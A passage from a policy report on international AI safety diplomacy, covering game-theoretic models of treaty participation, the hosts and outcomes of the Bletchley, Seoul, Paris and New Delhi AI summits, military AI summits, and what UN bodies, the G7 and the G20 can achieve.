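| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 77.5 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 6 | 93 |
| 20 | 15.5 | – | 310 |

Four members would each lose 0.5, so they would agree to do nothing. Five members would each gain 0.5. None of the five wants to leave, because the remaining four would stop contributing and the leaver would get 0. No sixth state wants to join, because its payoff would fall from 5 to 1.5. So five states join and fifteen stay out. A coalition lasts if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, and *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* applies this same test to infectious diseases.

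All 20 states would get 15.5 if they all joined, more than three times what even outsiders get when only five join. But a state that left the full agreement would get 19 from the other 19 contributors while contributing nothing. Those 19 could threaten to stop contributing, but each would still get 14.5 by continuing, so the threat isn't credible. The same threat is credible in the group of five, because if one left, the remaining four would be better off stopping.

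Barrett compares the choice of whether to join an agreement to a game of chicken, in which each country would prefer others to make the sacrifice but will step in if too few do. Every foreign ministry therefore has a reason to wait and see who else joins. An organiser needs to convince each of the first few governments that the agreement will fail without it.

In this game, more countries also join when there is less to gain. If a contribution cost 19.5 instead of 4.5, all 20 states would join, because the agreement would collapse if anyone left, since the remaining 19 would be worse off contributing. But each state would net only 0.5, for a total gain of 10, compared with a possible 310 when a contribution costs 4.5. Barrett concludes that countries are least able to sustain full cooperation when they most need it.

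One solution is a members-only benefit, which a country gets only if it joins and contributes. A state that joins loses a net 3.5 however many others have joined, because it gives up 4.5 and gets 1 back from its own contribution. A members-only benefit worth at least 3.5 cancels that loss. If all 20 states join, each gets 15.5 plus 3.5, or 19, the same as it would get by leaving. Barrett assumes that a state joins if doing so leaves it no worse off, so 3.5 is just enough. These figures leave out the cost of providing the benefit.

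The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its members threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it, according to *Earth stewardship*. The economist William Nordhaus has suggested a similar arrangement for the climate, in which members would give one another trade benefits that outsiders couldn't get. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* finds that rewards do the most good while few players cooperate, and that punishment becomes useful once cooperation has spread. It adds that punishment is very hard to use in international agreements. AI safety diplomacy is at an early stage, so rewards look like the better place to start.

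### Where AI does not fit the game

Barrett assumes identical states, but countries are very unequal in AI. Companies in the United States and China build most of the top models. Schwab and colleagues put even France and Canada outside the frontier, because Mistral AI and Cohere fall below the study's computing power threshold. Five countries without a frontier developer could fund research and share warnings, but they couldn't make the most important companies test their models before release. However, Marenia may give up very little by joining, because it has no developer to restrain.

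The game also assumes that everyone benefits equally and that nobody can exclude outsiders. This is true of some AI safety work, since a safer model benefits all its users. But members of an agreement could keep confidential test results or early warnings of an attack to themselves. The Paris Call's public repository will help countries that never signed, but signatories could limit its information-sharing to themselves.

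Another assumption is that each extra contributor adds the same amount. With AI, one country that refuses to join could undo much of the others' work if developers moved there to avoid the rules. Barrett points out that the Montreal Protocol's designers faced a similar problem, because production of banned chemicals could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

A government that would willingly contribute, rather than free-ride, may still hold back because it isn't sure others will join it. *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* notes that countries may be unwilling to cut emissions without assurance that others will do the same. An organiser could reassure such a government with a clause under which the obligations begin only when a certain number of countries have joined. Barrett thinks such clauses mostly help countries coordinate and seldom deter free-riders.

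Lastly, the states in the game know their costs and benefits, but real governments disagree about how dangerous AI is. If Marenia's cabinet thinks contributing has almost no benefit, it has no reason to join even a perfectly designed agreement.

The game applies best to burdensome commitments. It explains little about the Paris Call, which placed almost no burden on the governments that signed it. Free-riding will become a bigger problem when organisers ask governments to restrain their companies or fund an inspectorate.

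### Does wide agreement mean shallow demands?

Countries generally comply with the treaties they sign, but scholars disagree about why. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states keep their promises largely because of international norms, and that treaties rarely need sanctions. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance is high because "states are avoiding deep cooperation" (quoted in Barrett). In their view, governments that don't want to take on the burden of enforcement agree to things that need little enforcing. If they are right, a treaty with many members and perfect compliance may have changed hardly anything.

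Barrett adds that the Chayeses looked at compliance on its own, while Downs, Rocke and Barsoom mixed up complying with a treaty and joining it. Under international law, states are expected to keep their promises, but no norm obliges them to make any. He therefore assumed, for the sake of argument, that every member always complies, and still found that only a few countries joined when there was much to gain.

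Plant health treaties illustrate the trade-off. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* describes a regional agreement under which a committee recommends import controls by majority vote and members must use their best endeavours to apply them. The International Plant Protection Convention had 81 signatories but was weaker than the regional agreements. Two treaties are too few to establish a rule, and neighbours that share the same pests may have more reason to cooperate.

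National AI rules show a similar pattern. In the survey by Schwab and colleagues, 16 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of four areas, such as risk assessment and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction required model developers to have their models evaluated. These governments didn't need other countries' agreement to write their own rules, so diplomacy alone can't explain the shallowness. Many governments seem reluctant to impose binding duties even at home.

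The main reply to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom is that a shallow agreement can deepen later. A first agreement gets officials used to working together, may produce common ways of measuring risk, and can create jobs for people who will argue for the next step. Participants at the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe pointed to cybersecurity, where decades of collaboration led to shared classifications of vulnerabilities and a habit of exchanging information. Schwab and colleagues cite a practitioner's view that voluntary AI commitments could similarly become standards that work much like regulation.

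A shallow text may deepen over time, but nothing guarantees it. A government could instead sign a weak declaration, tell voters that it has dealt with the problem, and lose interest. Deepening seems more likely if the text sets up something that continues after the signing, such as an office, a database or a scheduled next meeting. By that standard, the Paris Call's repository of evaluation results is more promising than its passage on liability laws. If cybersecurity is any guide, deepening takes decades, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous systems within a few years.

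### When do governments listen to experts?

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem, how to test claims about it and what policy should achieve. He argued that governments turn to these experts when they are uncertain, and that the experts can then influence how governments see their interests. AI safety researchers hope to play this role.

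The ozone layer is a good example of Haas's argument. Once scientists had shown the damage, industrial countries could see that banning the chemicals was in their own interest. Barrett calculates that the benefit exceeded the cost by so much that each of them would have wanted a ban even if no other country had one. But the treaty still had to attract poorer countries and stop production from moving. On climate change, by contrast, scientists persuaded governments that the problem was real, but the costs were high and the Kyoto Protocol had no effective way to deter free-riders. Barrett says explicitly that an active epistemic community isn't enough for full cooperation.

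Many economists had backed the stimulus plan agreed at the 1978 Bonn summit, but Germany and Japan resisted it until the summit gave the plan's supporters in both countries an opening. Experts can also agree too early, because economists have argued ever since about whether the Bonn package was wise.

The September Call gives Haas some support, since it came so soon after the warnings from inside the AI companies. Talks between political leaders and AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian in June, reported by ABC Color, had partly prepared the way for it. But the American government had the same warnings and far better access to the people giving them, and it didn't sign. Norway had much the same information but no frontier industry to protect.

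Experts also have less influence when they agree about one problem and the government is worried about another. At the meeting that Tewari and Hickok describe, many participants, particularly those from the Global South, said that AI safety was primarily about harms already happening, such as biased results and misinformation. One of them spoke of a "tyranny of small differences", in which people share goals such as transparency but can't agree on which harms should come first. If Marenia's health minister is worried about chatbots giving patients bad advice, a letter about loss of control may not interest her, even with fifty signatures. A researcher who can help her test those chatbots is more likely to get her attention, and may later be able to explain why the same testers should look at frontier models.

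## Why do countries host AI summits, and what does the host change?

Most governments have good reasons to wait before joining an AI safety initiative, but hosting a summit gives a government a deadline. Once Marenia's prime minister has announced the date of a summit, her ministries have to agree on a position by then, the finance ministry has to find the money, and the diplomats have to persuade other countries to come. The host will also almost certainly sign the resulting text, as France did with the Paris Call.

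Four countries have hosted the main series of AI summits: Britain (Bletchley Park, November 2023), South Korea (Seoul, May 2024), France (Paris, February 2025) and India (New Delhi, February 2026). Each host changed the subject, the guest list and the text, so an organiser who helps choose the host also helps decide much of what the summit will cover.

### What a host gains and what it pays

The most visible benefit of hosting is prestige. The New Delhi summit drew delegations from more than 100 countries, including over 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. The heads of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also attended, although India's own AI developers are much smaller than these companies. After a difficult year in foreign policy, Prime Minister Narendra Modi could show voters that the leaders of the AI industry had come to him.

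Companies and ministries also hold announcements for a summit. Microsoft said in Delhi that it was on track to invest 50 billion dollars by the end of the decade to bring AI to lower-income countries. The Indian government promised more than 20,000 AI processors beyond the 38,000 it already offered to researchers and firms, and the Indian developer Sarvam AI launched new language models. Some of this would have happened anyway ("on track" suggests that Microsoft already had the plan), but announcing it at the summit publicly associates the host with it.

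Other gains are purely domestic, such as good publicity at home. During the summit, India set a world record for pledges to an AI responsibility campaign, with 250,946 in 24 hours against a target of 5,000.

Hosting takes money and officials' time, and it risks embarrassment. At the Delhi exhibition, a university presented a robot dog as its own work, social media users recognised it as a Chinese product, and the opposition used this against the government. A security lockdown before Modi's visit left delegates without food or water, and protesters from the opposition's youth wing got into the venue. A host also takes the blame for diplomatic failure, and reporters will ask it what went wrong if a large country refuses to sign.

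A host gains something less visible as well, which is control over the negotiation.

### How the chair steers a negotiation

The host usually chairs the talks. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) argues that governments, which guard their authority closely, let one of their number run a negotiation because talks among many countries tend to fail in predictable ways without a chair. The agenda gets overcrowded, or it never settles because any proposal can lose to another that appeals to a different coalition. Governments hide what they would accept, so talks can collapse even when a deal is possible. A group of countries also needs somebody to speak for it to outsiders.

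To solve these problems, governments give the chair power through private information and control of procedure. Delegations tell the chair in private how far they can compromise, which they would not tell one another. The chair decides how often delegations meet, whether they meet together or in small groups, and whether they work from competing drafts or from a single text the chair has written. During meetings, the chair gives people the floor and sums up what they have agreed.

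Suppose countries at a summit are arguing about how quickly they must report a serious AI incident. Marenia publicly demands 14 days but has privately told the host that it could accept as few as three. Its neighbour demands one day but has told the host that it could accept up to ten. Only the host knows that any deadline from three to ten days would satisfy both, so it can save the talks by proposing a deadline in that range. It can also favour its own AI companies, which would like more time, by proposing ten days, and both delegations will still be relieved to have a deal.

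Tallberg expects chairs to use their position for everyone's benefit and also for their own. His article presents the theory, which he tested in a book, mainly on negotiations in the European Union, where member states meet constantly and a permanent staff supports the chair.

The host of an AI summit has a great deal of power over the draft agreement but much less over whether countries sign it. Unlike the chair of an established organisation, the host chooses whom to invite. There is also no permanent secretariat, so the knowledge built up during the talks stays with the host's own civil servants. Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that the series relied heavily on each host's ability to organise a complex event quickly and secure commitments. But no country has to agree to anything, and a delegation that dislikes the draft can go home without signing or delaying the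 end of the summit.

A host can use this power most easily by leaving something out. In May 2026 the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan had started, updated its framework for companies' reports. France hosted the G7 leaders in Évian a month later, and their texts did not mention the process, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. In November, Japan declined to join another French-hosted text and promoted the Hiroshima process there instead. There is no evidence that the omission caused the refusal, but Japanese diplomats would have noticed the omission.

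A host that pushes its own interest too hard may lose the ability to mediate. In *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, Walker and Biedenkopf (2020) found that negotiators in global climate talks let a chair go beyond procedure and propose compromises only when they trusted the chair to be competent and to act in good faith and in everyone's interest. Without that trust, delegations would presumably also stop telling the chair their real limits, which would shrink the information advantage that Tallberg describes.

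### Bletchley Park, 2023

Five months before the summit, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he wanted his country to be the home of global AI safety regulation. Britain had left the European Union, whose AI law was likely to set the rules for much of the continent, and it had Google DeepMind in London. A summit on the risks of the most capable systems suited a government that had expertise in the subject and wanted a role in regulating it.

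Britain, the host, shared attention with the United States. According to the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), a comparison of 40 countries led by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Britain established its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, the second day of the summit. The United States had announced its own institute the day before.

Britain kept the guest list short. Governments, AI companies, civil society groups and academics attended, and 28 countries and the European Union signed the declaration, according to the Australian Government. Every attending country signed. China's signature makes this a better result than it looks, but Britain had largely fixed the number of signatures in advance by choosing which countries to invite.

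China's attendance at Bletchley was highly uncertain beforehand, according to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024). Beijing had announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative only weeks earlier. In it, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), China insists that countries should be the only actors in international cooperation on AI, whereas Bletchley included companies. Some members of Sunak's party, including the former prime minister Liz Truss, objected to inviting China. Sunak argued that no serious AI strategy could leave out the leading AI powers. As host, he also had reason to want China there because the summit would otherwise have consisted mostly of countries friendly to the United States.

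The main text was mild enough for such a mixed group because a government could sign it without changing anything. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's potential to improve wellbeing and prosperity. Computer Weekly reported that the signatories agreed to identify safety risks of shared concern, build a common scientific understanding of them, and develop risk-based policies, while accepting that national approaches might differ.

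Britain put the harder part in a separate text on safety testing, which set out a framework for government agencies to test the next generation of models. Ten countries signed it, including Britain, the United States and several large European states, and so did leading technology companies, according to Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. China did not sign. Britain therefore got China's signature on a shared view of the problem and its allies' signatures on something closer to a programme of work, without asking either group to accept the other's text.

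### Seoul, 2024

South Korea held the next summit six months later, with Britain as co-chair. The meeting was smaller, and leaders took part online. Ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' Seoul Declaration on 21 May, and 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

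The Korean government's motive is less clear than Sunak's. It hosted a second summit in September 2024, on military AI, and opened its own AI safety institute in November. Three such steps in seven months suggest that it wanted to be among the countries that shape international AI policy. Korea's influence on the agenda shows in the Seoul texts, which put innovation and inclusivity alongside safety. This made room for countries that worried more about falling behind than about catastrophe.

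China did not sign at the Seoul summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, gives no reason but notes that Beijing did not rule out taking part again. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI did sign the summit's company commitments, along with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others. An organiser should be careful about using a company's signature to predict what its government will do.

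Those commitments were Seoul's most demanding result. The sixteen developers promised to publish their plans for severe risks, test their models by attacking them, and protect the files that contain the trained models. Many fell short, but they all had a specific task and a deadline because they knew another summit was coming.

Governments respond to such deadlines as well. The index's list of national institutes dates France's agreement to create an AI evaluation centre to 22 May 2024, the second day of the Seoul summit. Singapore named its institute in the same month. Canada launched one on 12 November and South Korea on 27 November, before and after the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Ministers like to have something to present at a meeting, and a host can encourage this by asking each delegation in advance what it plans to announce. Some of the institutes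 would have opened anyway, but perhaps in a different month.

### Paris, 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave it a much wider programme, with tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture. President Macron wanted to show that France was a good place to build AI. On the eve of the summit he announced 109 billion euros of planned private AI investment in France, and he also had a French company, Mistral AI, to promote. Brookings traces a French strategy from this summit to the G7 meeting in Évian, where executives from six large AI companies, including Mistral, had lunch with the leaders. France brought company heads together with heads of state at both events.

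The third summit's wider programme brought in more countries. Sixty-one signed the final statement, including China, which had not signed the Seoul text. But the United States refused to sign, as did Britain, which had hosted the first summit.

There are several explanations for the two refusals. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes them to the words "inclusive and sustainable". *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in The Times that Washington had made it a condition that the draft not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. Vance then told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

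The published statement, as posted by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), fits the idea that France met only some of these conditions. The passage on safety includes praise for Bletchley and Seoul, then covers information integrity and transparency, but does not mention existential risk. But the statement kept the words "sustainable and inclusive", and it also refers to an upcoming forum run with UNESCO, a UN agency.

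The British government gave almost the opposite explanation. It said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal with the harder questions about national security. If this is true, France lost the United States because the statement contained too much and Britain because it contained too little. The British government may also have been glad not to sign a text that the United States had just rejected. Both explanations could be true, and outsiders cannot tell how much each one mattered.

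France could cut the text until the United States accepted it, or keep the words that mattered to other guests and publish without the Americans. Every host of a large meeting will face this choice. The text France published was weak on safety and still lacked the most important signature, that of the United States. RUSI describes the leaked draft as vague and lacking firm commitments, with only a passing reference to the aims of Bletchley.

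The statement did help France by naming other countries' upcoming events as milestones, including a summit in Kigali, a forum hosted by Thailand and the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The host gives up nothing by including such a sentence, and an official in Rwanda, Thailand or China can show it to her minister.

The safety plans that developers promised in Seoul were due at the Paris summit, but companies made no new promise there that was as specific. The largest sums announced in Paris were for data centres.

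### New Delhi, 2026

India, the first host from the Global South, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It organised the work around "People, Planet and Progress", with seven working groups. One covered safe and trusted AI, and the others covered topics such as economic growth, skills and access to AI resources. India also opened an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. Critics complained that the event resembled a trade fair, and that company executives had a round table with political leaders while civil society had nothing equivalent.

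Modi's government cared about the number of signatures, so it held back the final declaration for a day to let more countries join, and published it on 21 February. According to reports at the time, nearly 90 countries and international organisations endorsed it, including the United States, Britain and China. This was the first time since Bletchley that all three had supported the main text of an AI summit.

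The one-day wait could work because the declaration required little of its signatories. It described voluntary initiatives and shared goals, so an official could approve it by telephone. A finance ministry would not have approved a promise to fund an inspectorate in a day or two. Even the American delegation, which had come to promote American technology and rejected global AI governance, could sign the declaration.

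The companies' promises were also less demanding than those made in Seoul. Developers said they would share anonymised information on how people use AI and test their models in more languages and local settings. Both promises are useful, particularly for a country with India's many languages, but neither covers when a company should stop.

### Did more countries sign as the texts demanded less?

| Summit | Theme | Signatories of the main text | What companies promised |
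|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Safety | 28 countries and the EU | To work with governments on testing new models |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers) | To test models and publish plans for severe risks |
| Paris, 2025 | Action | 61 countries | Mainly investment |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Impact | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | To share usage data and test in more languages |

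The number of signatures roughly tripled as the summits' theme moved from safety to action to impact. The increase may not simply reflect a trade-off between breadth and depth, because the hosts also invited more countries each time, and those not invited to Bletchley had not rejected its text. The subject changed too, and a declaration about access to AI is relevant to many governments that have no frontier developer to regulate.

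The Bletchley summit allows a fairer comparison, because one host sought signatures for two texts in the same week. Twenty-eight countries signed the general declaration and ten signed the text on testing. But Britain chose which countries to ask, so the gap reflects Britain's judgement of who would agree at least as much as it reflects the countries' own decisions.

The main declarations did not become steadily less demanding, since Bletchley's already asked little. The more demanding commitments were in companion texts for small groups and for companies, and the main loss after Seoul was these companion texts. An undemanding declaration can still lose important countries if they dislike its wording, as happened in Paris. An organiser who wants a broad declaration should therefore ask the host which companion texts are planned and who will be asked to sign them.

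The *Global Index for AI Safety* lists five international items for governments, and only six of its 40 countries are marked as taking part in all five: Britain, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2025), a World Internet Conference report that Zeng co-led, repeats this finding and describes the five items as declarations and initiatives.

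The index behind the figure covers four texts and one meeting. Two of the texts are the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement, and the other two are about military AI. The meeting was the first of the network of safety institutes, where there was nothing to sign. So the figure is not quite the share of countries that have signed the five leading AI safety texts, as people often describe it. The index dates from February 2025 and leaves out the Paris and New Delhi summits.

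Its data on the military texts look incomplete too. The index marks only 11 of its 40 countries as supporters of the 2023 military text, which about 60 countries endorsed. That would leave nearly 50 supporters outside a list that includes most of the large and rich countries. This can't change the headline result much, because only eight of the 40 have a mark for the network meeting, and all of those except Australia and Canada already have full scores. If the other columns are right, the true number of countries with full scores is between six and eight.

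The bottom of the table is more relevant to recruitment. Finland and Norway led the September Call, and Denmark and South Africa signed it, but none of the four had signed the Bletchley Declaration or the Seoul statement. An organiser who used past signatures to pick promising governments would have left out Finland and Norway, the two that mattered most.

### The summits on military AI

A parallel series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), is a useful comparison because its subject stayed the same while the hosts changed.

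The Netherlands held the first summit in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding "call to action", though some participants wanted negotiations on binding law. The United States used the summit to propose its own political declaration on the military use of AI. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that support for the US declaration grew from 47 states in 2023 to 58 by the end of 2024. A guest can thus use another country's summit to launch a rival text, and the host may have to accept this if the guest is important enough.

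South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. It produced a "blueprint for action" that went into more detail on how armed forces should use AI. Around 60 countries endorsed it, about as many as had endorsed the first summit's text, but this similar total does not reflect the loss of China, one of the two most important signatories.

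The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. According to press reports, about 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the text, and neither the United States nor China did. That is a steep fall from about 60, though it counts only endorsements made by the end of the meeting, and governments sometimes join later, as they did with the American declaration.

The new text was still not binding, but it was more concrete than the earlier ones, so the drop in signatures fits the view that more demanding texts get fewer. Another possible explanation is political, since the American government had changed and its relations with Europe had worsened. But the same American government signed the declaration in New Delhi two weeks later, so general hostility to international texts on AI cannot explain both decisions. The subject and the wording must have mattered too, and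 armed forces are probably the last part of any government to accept outside advice on their technology.

Kenya will host the fourth summit on 14 and 15 April 2027. It was a co-host in Seoul, so its officials have already seen from the inside how such a meeting works. Other countries curious about hosting could also start as co-hosts.

### Geneva, 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in the main series, in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, confirmed the plan around the time of the New Delhi summit. An organiser who wants safety to feature more prominently than it did in India should talk to the Swiss government before it settles the programme and guest list, because later requests will have to replace something already planned.

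Most countries already keep diplomats in Geneva for the United Nations, so a small state can send somebody to a summit there without paying for a delegation. Switzerland also works with the ITU on its annual AI for Good summit, which gives it experience with large AI meetings. It signed at Bletchley and Seoul but was not among the listed signatories when the September Call and the Paris Call came out. Its absence may help it with governments that dislike those texts, but also leaves it unclear how hard it would push for testing or limits.

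A memo by Velasco and colleagues proposed that the previous, current and next hosts form a "troika" to plan the agenda together. India, Switzerland and the Emirates could do this now. Because the Emirates signed the September Call, a supporter of that text would have some influence over the next two summits if the three coordinate. Under the memo's proposal, each host would still decide what its own summit produces, so the troika could remind a host of earlier promises but could not enforce them.

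The same memo recommends that countries bid to host, with some rotation between regions, and that the host be chosen two years ahead. Bidding would let an organiser ask candidates for promises while they are still competing. But the memo would let only a core group of leading AI countries vote or bid, which would exclude Marenia. Its recommendation that the leading AI companies join the core group deserves some caution, since two of its 30 authors work for Google DeepMind.

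### Choosing a host

An organiser rarely has many willing governments to choose from, perhaps two or three, and should first compare their relations with the US and China. The best host is one to which both powers would send somebody senior, and whose chair they would speak to frankly. A close ally of one power can be such a host, as Britain was in 2023, but it has to earn the other's trust first. Singapore is a promising candidate because it has a mark for all five of the index's government items and signed the September Call. More countries are suitable if the organiser needs only one of the two powers, or neither.

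The host's visa decisions affect which experts can attend. A host should be able to admit Chinese scientists, American officials, and activists from poor countries whose visa applications are often delayed or refused. The organiser should send the guest list early and ask the host government for a named official who can deal with urgent cases. A country should not advertise a summit as global if it cannot promise entry to everyone on the list, though it could still host a meeting of allies.

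If the host asks AI companies to help pay for the summit, cautious governments will wonder whether the companies got influence over the agenda in return. Philanthropic money is easier to defend, though a foreign ministry may still want to know where the charity got it. Marenia could spend less by hosting 25 delegations at a university instead of holding a summit with an exhibition hall. A small meeting also makes it easier to discuss a difficult text.

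A host's staff matter more than its venue. Velasco and colleagues point out that the early summits benefited from hosts with expertise in advanced AI safety, which later hosts may lack. One remedy is a co-chair, as Britain was in Seoul, because an experienced government can help a newer host with the draft and the invitations. Researchers can also lend the host two or three people for the whole preparation, but the host's own diplomats need to stay in charge of the negotiation, because other delegations will not tell their real limits to somebody who works for a campaign group.

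The hardest thing to secure is the host's willingness to keep safety on the agenda when investors and other ministries want the time. The organiser should ask for a leaders' session on frontier AI, a working group with a named chair, and a second text for countries ready to do more than endorse a declaration, rather than settle for a warm speech by the digital minister. It should ask before it publicly backs the host's plan, because the host has less reason to agree afterwards.

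No candidate host will do well on everything. An organiser can find money, experts and an extra visa officer from outside, but it cannot make other governments trust the host or make a reluctant prime minister care about the subject. A poorer country with good relations and a serious interest in safety is therefore a better choice than a rich one that mainly wants the exhibition.

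## Which official forums can bring which countries in?

A summit host chooses whom to invite, whereas an existing international body already has members, voting rules and a calendar. An organiser who takes a proposal to such a body can reach all its members at once, including those that will try to block it.

Other forums might fill the gaps left by the two declarations that leaders made in autumn 2026. Neither included the United States, China or India, and no Latin American country was on the official lists for either.

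| Forum | Who has a seat | How it decides | Who can block | Pace | What it can produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 states | Majority vote, or two-thirds on important questions | No single state | Resolutions every autumn | Non-binding resolutions, new bodies, treaty conferences |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | The experts agree their own report | No government | One report a year | An assessment of the evidence |
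| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society taking part | Co-chairs write a summary | No single state, at the first meeting | One meeting a year | A summary, later perhaps shared priorities |
| UN Security Council | 15 states | Nine votes and no veto | Any of the five permanent members | Days to call a meeting | Briefings, statements, binding resolutions |
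| G7 | Seven countries and the EU | Consensus | Any member | One leaders' summit a year | Statements and joint programmes |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Consensus | Any member, in principle | One leaders' summit a year | Statements and principles |
| Network of AI institutes | Institutes from nine countries and the EU | Each institute decides what to join | Nobody, for work the others do without it | Months for a joint test | Shared testing methods |
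| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 128 states | Consensus | Any party | Years | Binding protocols |
| US-led declaration on military AI | States that endorse it | Each state decides for itself | Nobody | Open at any time | Non-binding commitments |

Marenia has a vote in the General Assembly and a seat at the Global Dialogue because it belongs to the UN. It could join the weapons convention or endorse the military declaration at any time. But it can attend the G7 or G20 only if the chair invites it, it would have to be elected to the Security Council, and it would need a testing institute to offer the network anything.

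### The General Assembly and its scientific panel

No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so it can create a body, fund it from the UN budget or call a conference to negotiate a treaty even if a great power objects. Its resolutions do not legally bind governments.

One example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 by a resolution that passed without a vote. Secretary-General António Guterres had set up a 39-member advisory body in 2023 that included company executives and officials, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital technology office reviewed the applications, and Guterres then proposed 40 names to the Assembly. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, so the United States and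 China have two each.

The American government opposed the list, arguing that the UN was going beyond its mandate. The Assembly appointed all 40 people on it anyway on 12 February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote, so the result is less of a worldwide endorsement than it sounds, although most of America's allies voted in favor.

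The panel's members serve in a personal capacity for three years. They report annually on the evidence, but may not tell governments which policies to adopt or cover military uses. Yoshua Bengio, whose organisation LawZero signed the Paris Call, co-chairs the panel. An organiser will find the panel most useful when talking to a ministry that distrusts experts from San Francisco or London. Marenia's foreign minister can tell her colleagues that the assessment comes from a group that UN members appointed, with scientists from every region.

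The 2025 resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. Every UN member can speak there. The resolution called for only a co-chairs' summary from this first meeting, which governments could not block and do not have to act on. The next meeting is due in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs have a harder job, because they are asked to look for common understandings among governments on priorities. An organiser who wants incident reporting to be one of those priorities should talk to delegations well before then.

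The first Dialogue came almost three years after the advisory body. The Assembly also depends on money from its members, and the United States is the largest contributor to the UN's regular budget. The United States can't veto a new AI institution in the Assembly, but it can decline to join it and refuse to pay.

### The Security Council

Of these forums, only the Security Council could impose a duty on a country that objects, since its resolutions can bind every UN member. But the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, both have a veto, so the Council could not impose rules on either country without its agreement.

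A veto can't prevent a meeting, though, and the Council's presidency passes to a different member every month. France used its turn in September 2026 to hold a briefing on AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio addressed the members on 23 September, two days after Norway and Finland published their Call. According to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*, the Council first met on AI in 2023, and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired another meeting in 2024. A European diplomat told The Straits Times that AI was within the Council's mandate because interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war.

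Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted countries to agree that nobody may use AI to make biological weapons. He also wanted them to test models by shared standards, improve verification, and set up international reporting of serious incidents. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Delangue spent part of his time promoting open-source AI. Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) reports him saying that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American models had more restrictions.

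In their replies, France wanted an international framework, and China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory body. He said governments should build their own expertise and focus international cooperation on sharing best practices. His position rules out the institution that the September Call proposed, but it leaves room for work on testing methods.

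A briefing like this can happen quickly partly because it requires no vote. It gets ministers to state a position in public and gives the experts an audience they could not get at their own conferences. Three of the Council's ten elected members in 2026 (Bahrain, Denmark and Latvia) had signed the September Call, and two of them keep their seats until the end of 2027. They could ask for a follow-up without first persuading the United States or China.

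### The G7 and the G20

The G7 consists of Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States, together with the EU. It has no charter or permanent staff. The seven leaders and their advisers can settle a text quickly if they agree, but any one leader can keep a sentence out.

Company heads get unusually direct access to leaders at the G7. At the lunch in Évian on 17 June 2026, Altman asked the leaders for an international forum on AI. The G7 could start such a forum but could hardly be the forum itself, because it has no members from Africa or Latin America and leaves out China and India. Japan faced this problem with the Hiroshima AI Process and responded by opening a Friends Group to countries outside the G7. The group started in May 2024 with 49 countries and regions, including the G7's members.

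Now is a bad time for an organiser to seek G7 rules on frontier AI. The United States is due to take over the G7 presidency in 2027, and President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. An American chair might still accept something on cyberattacks or protecting model files from theft.

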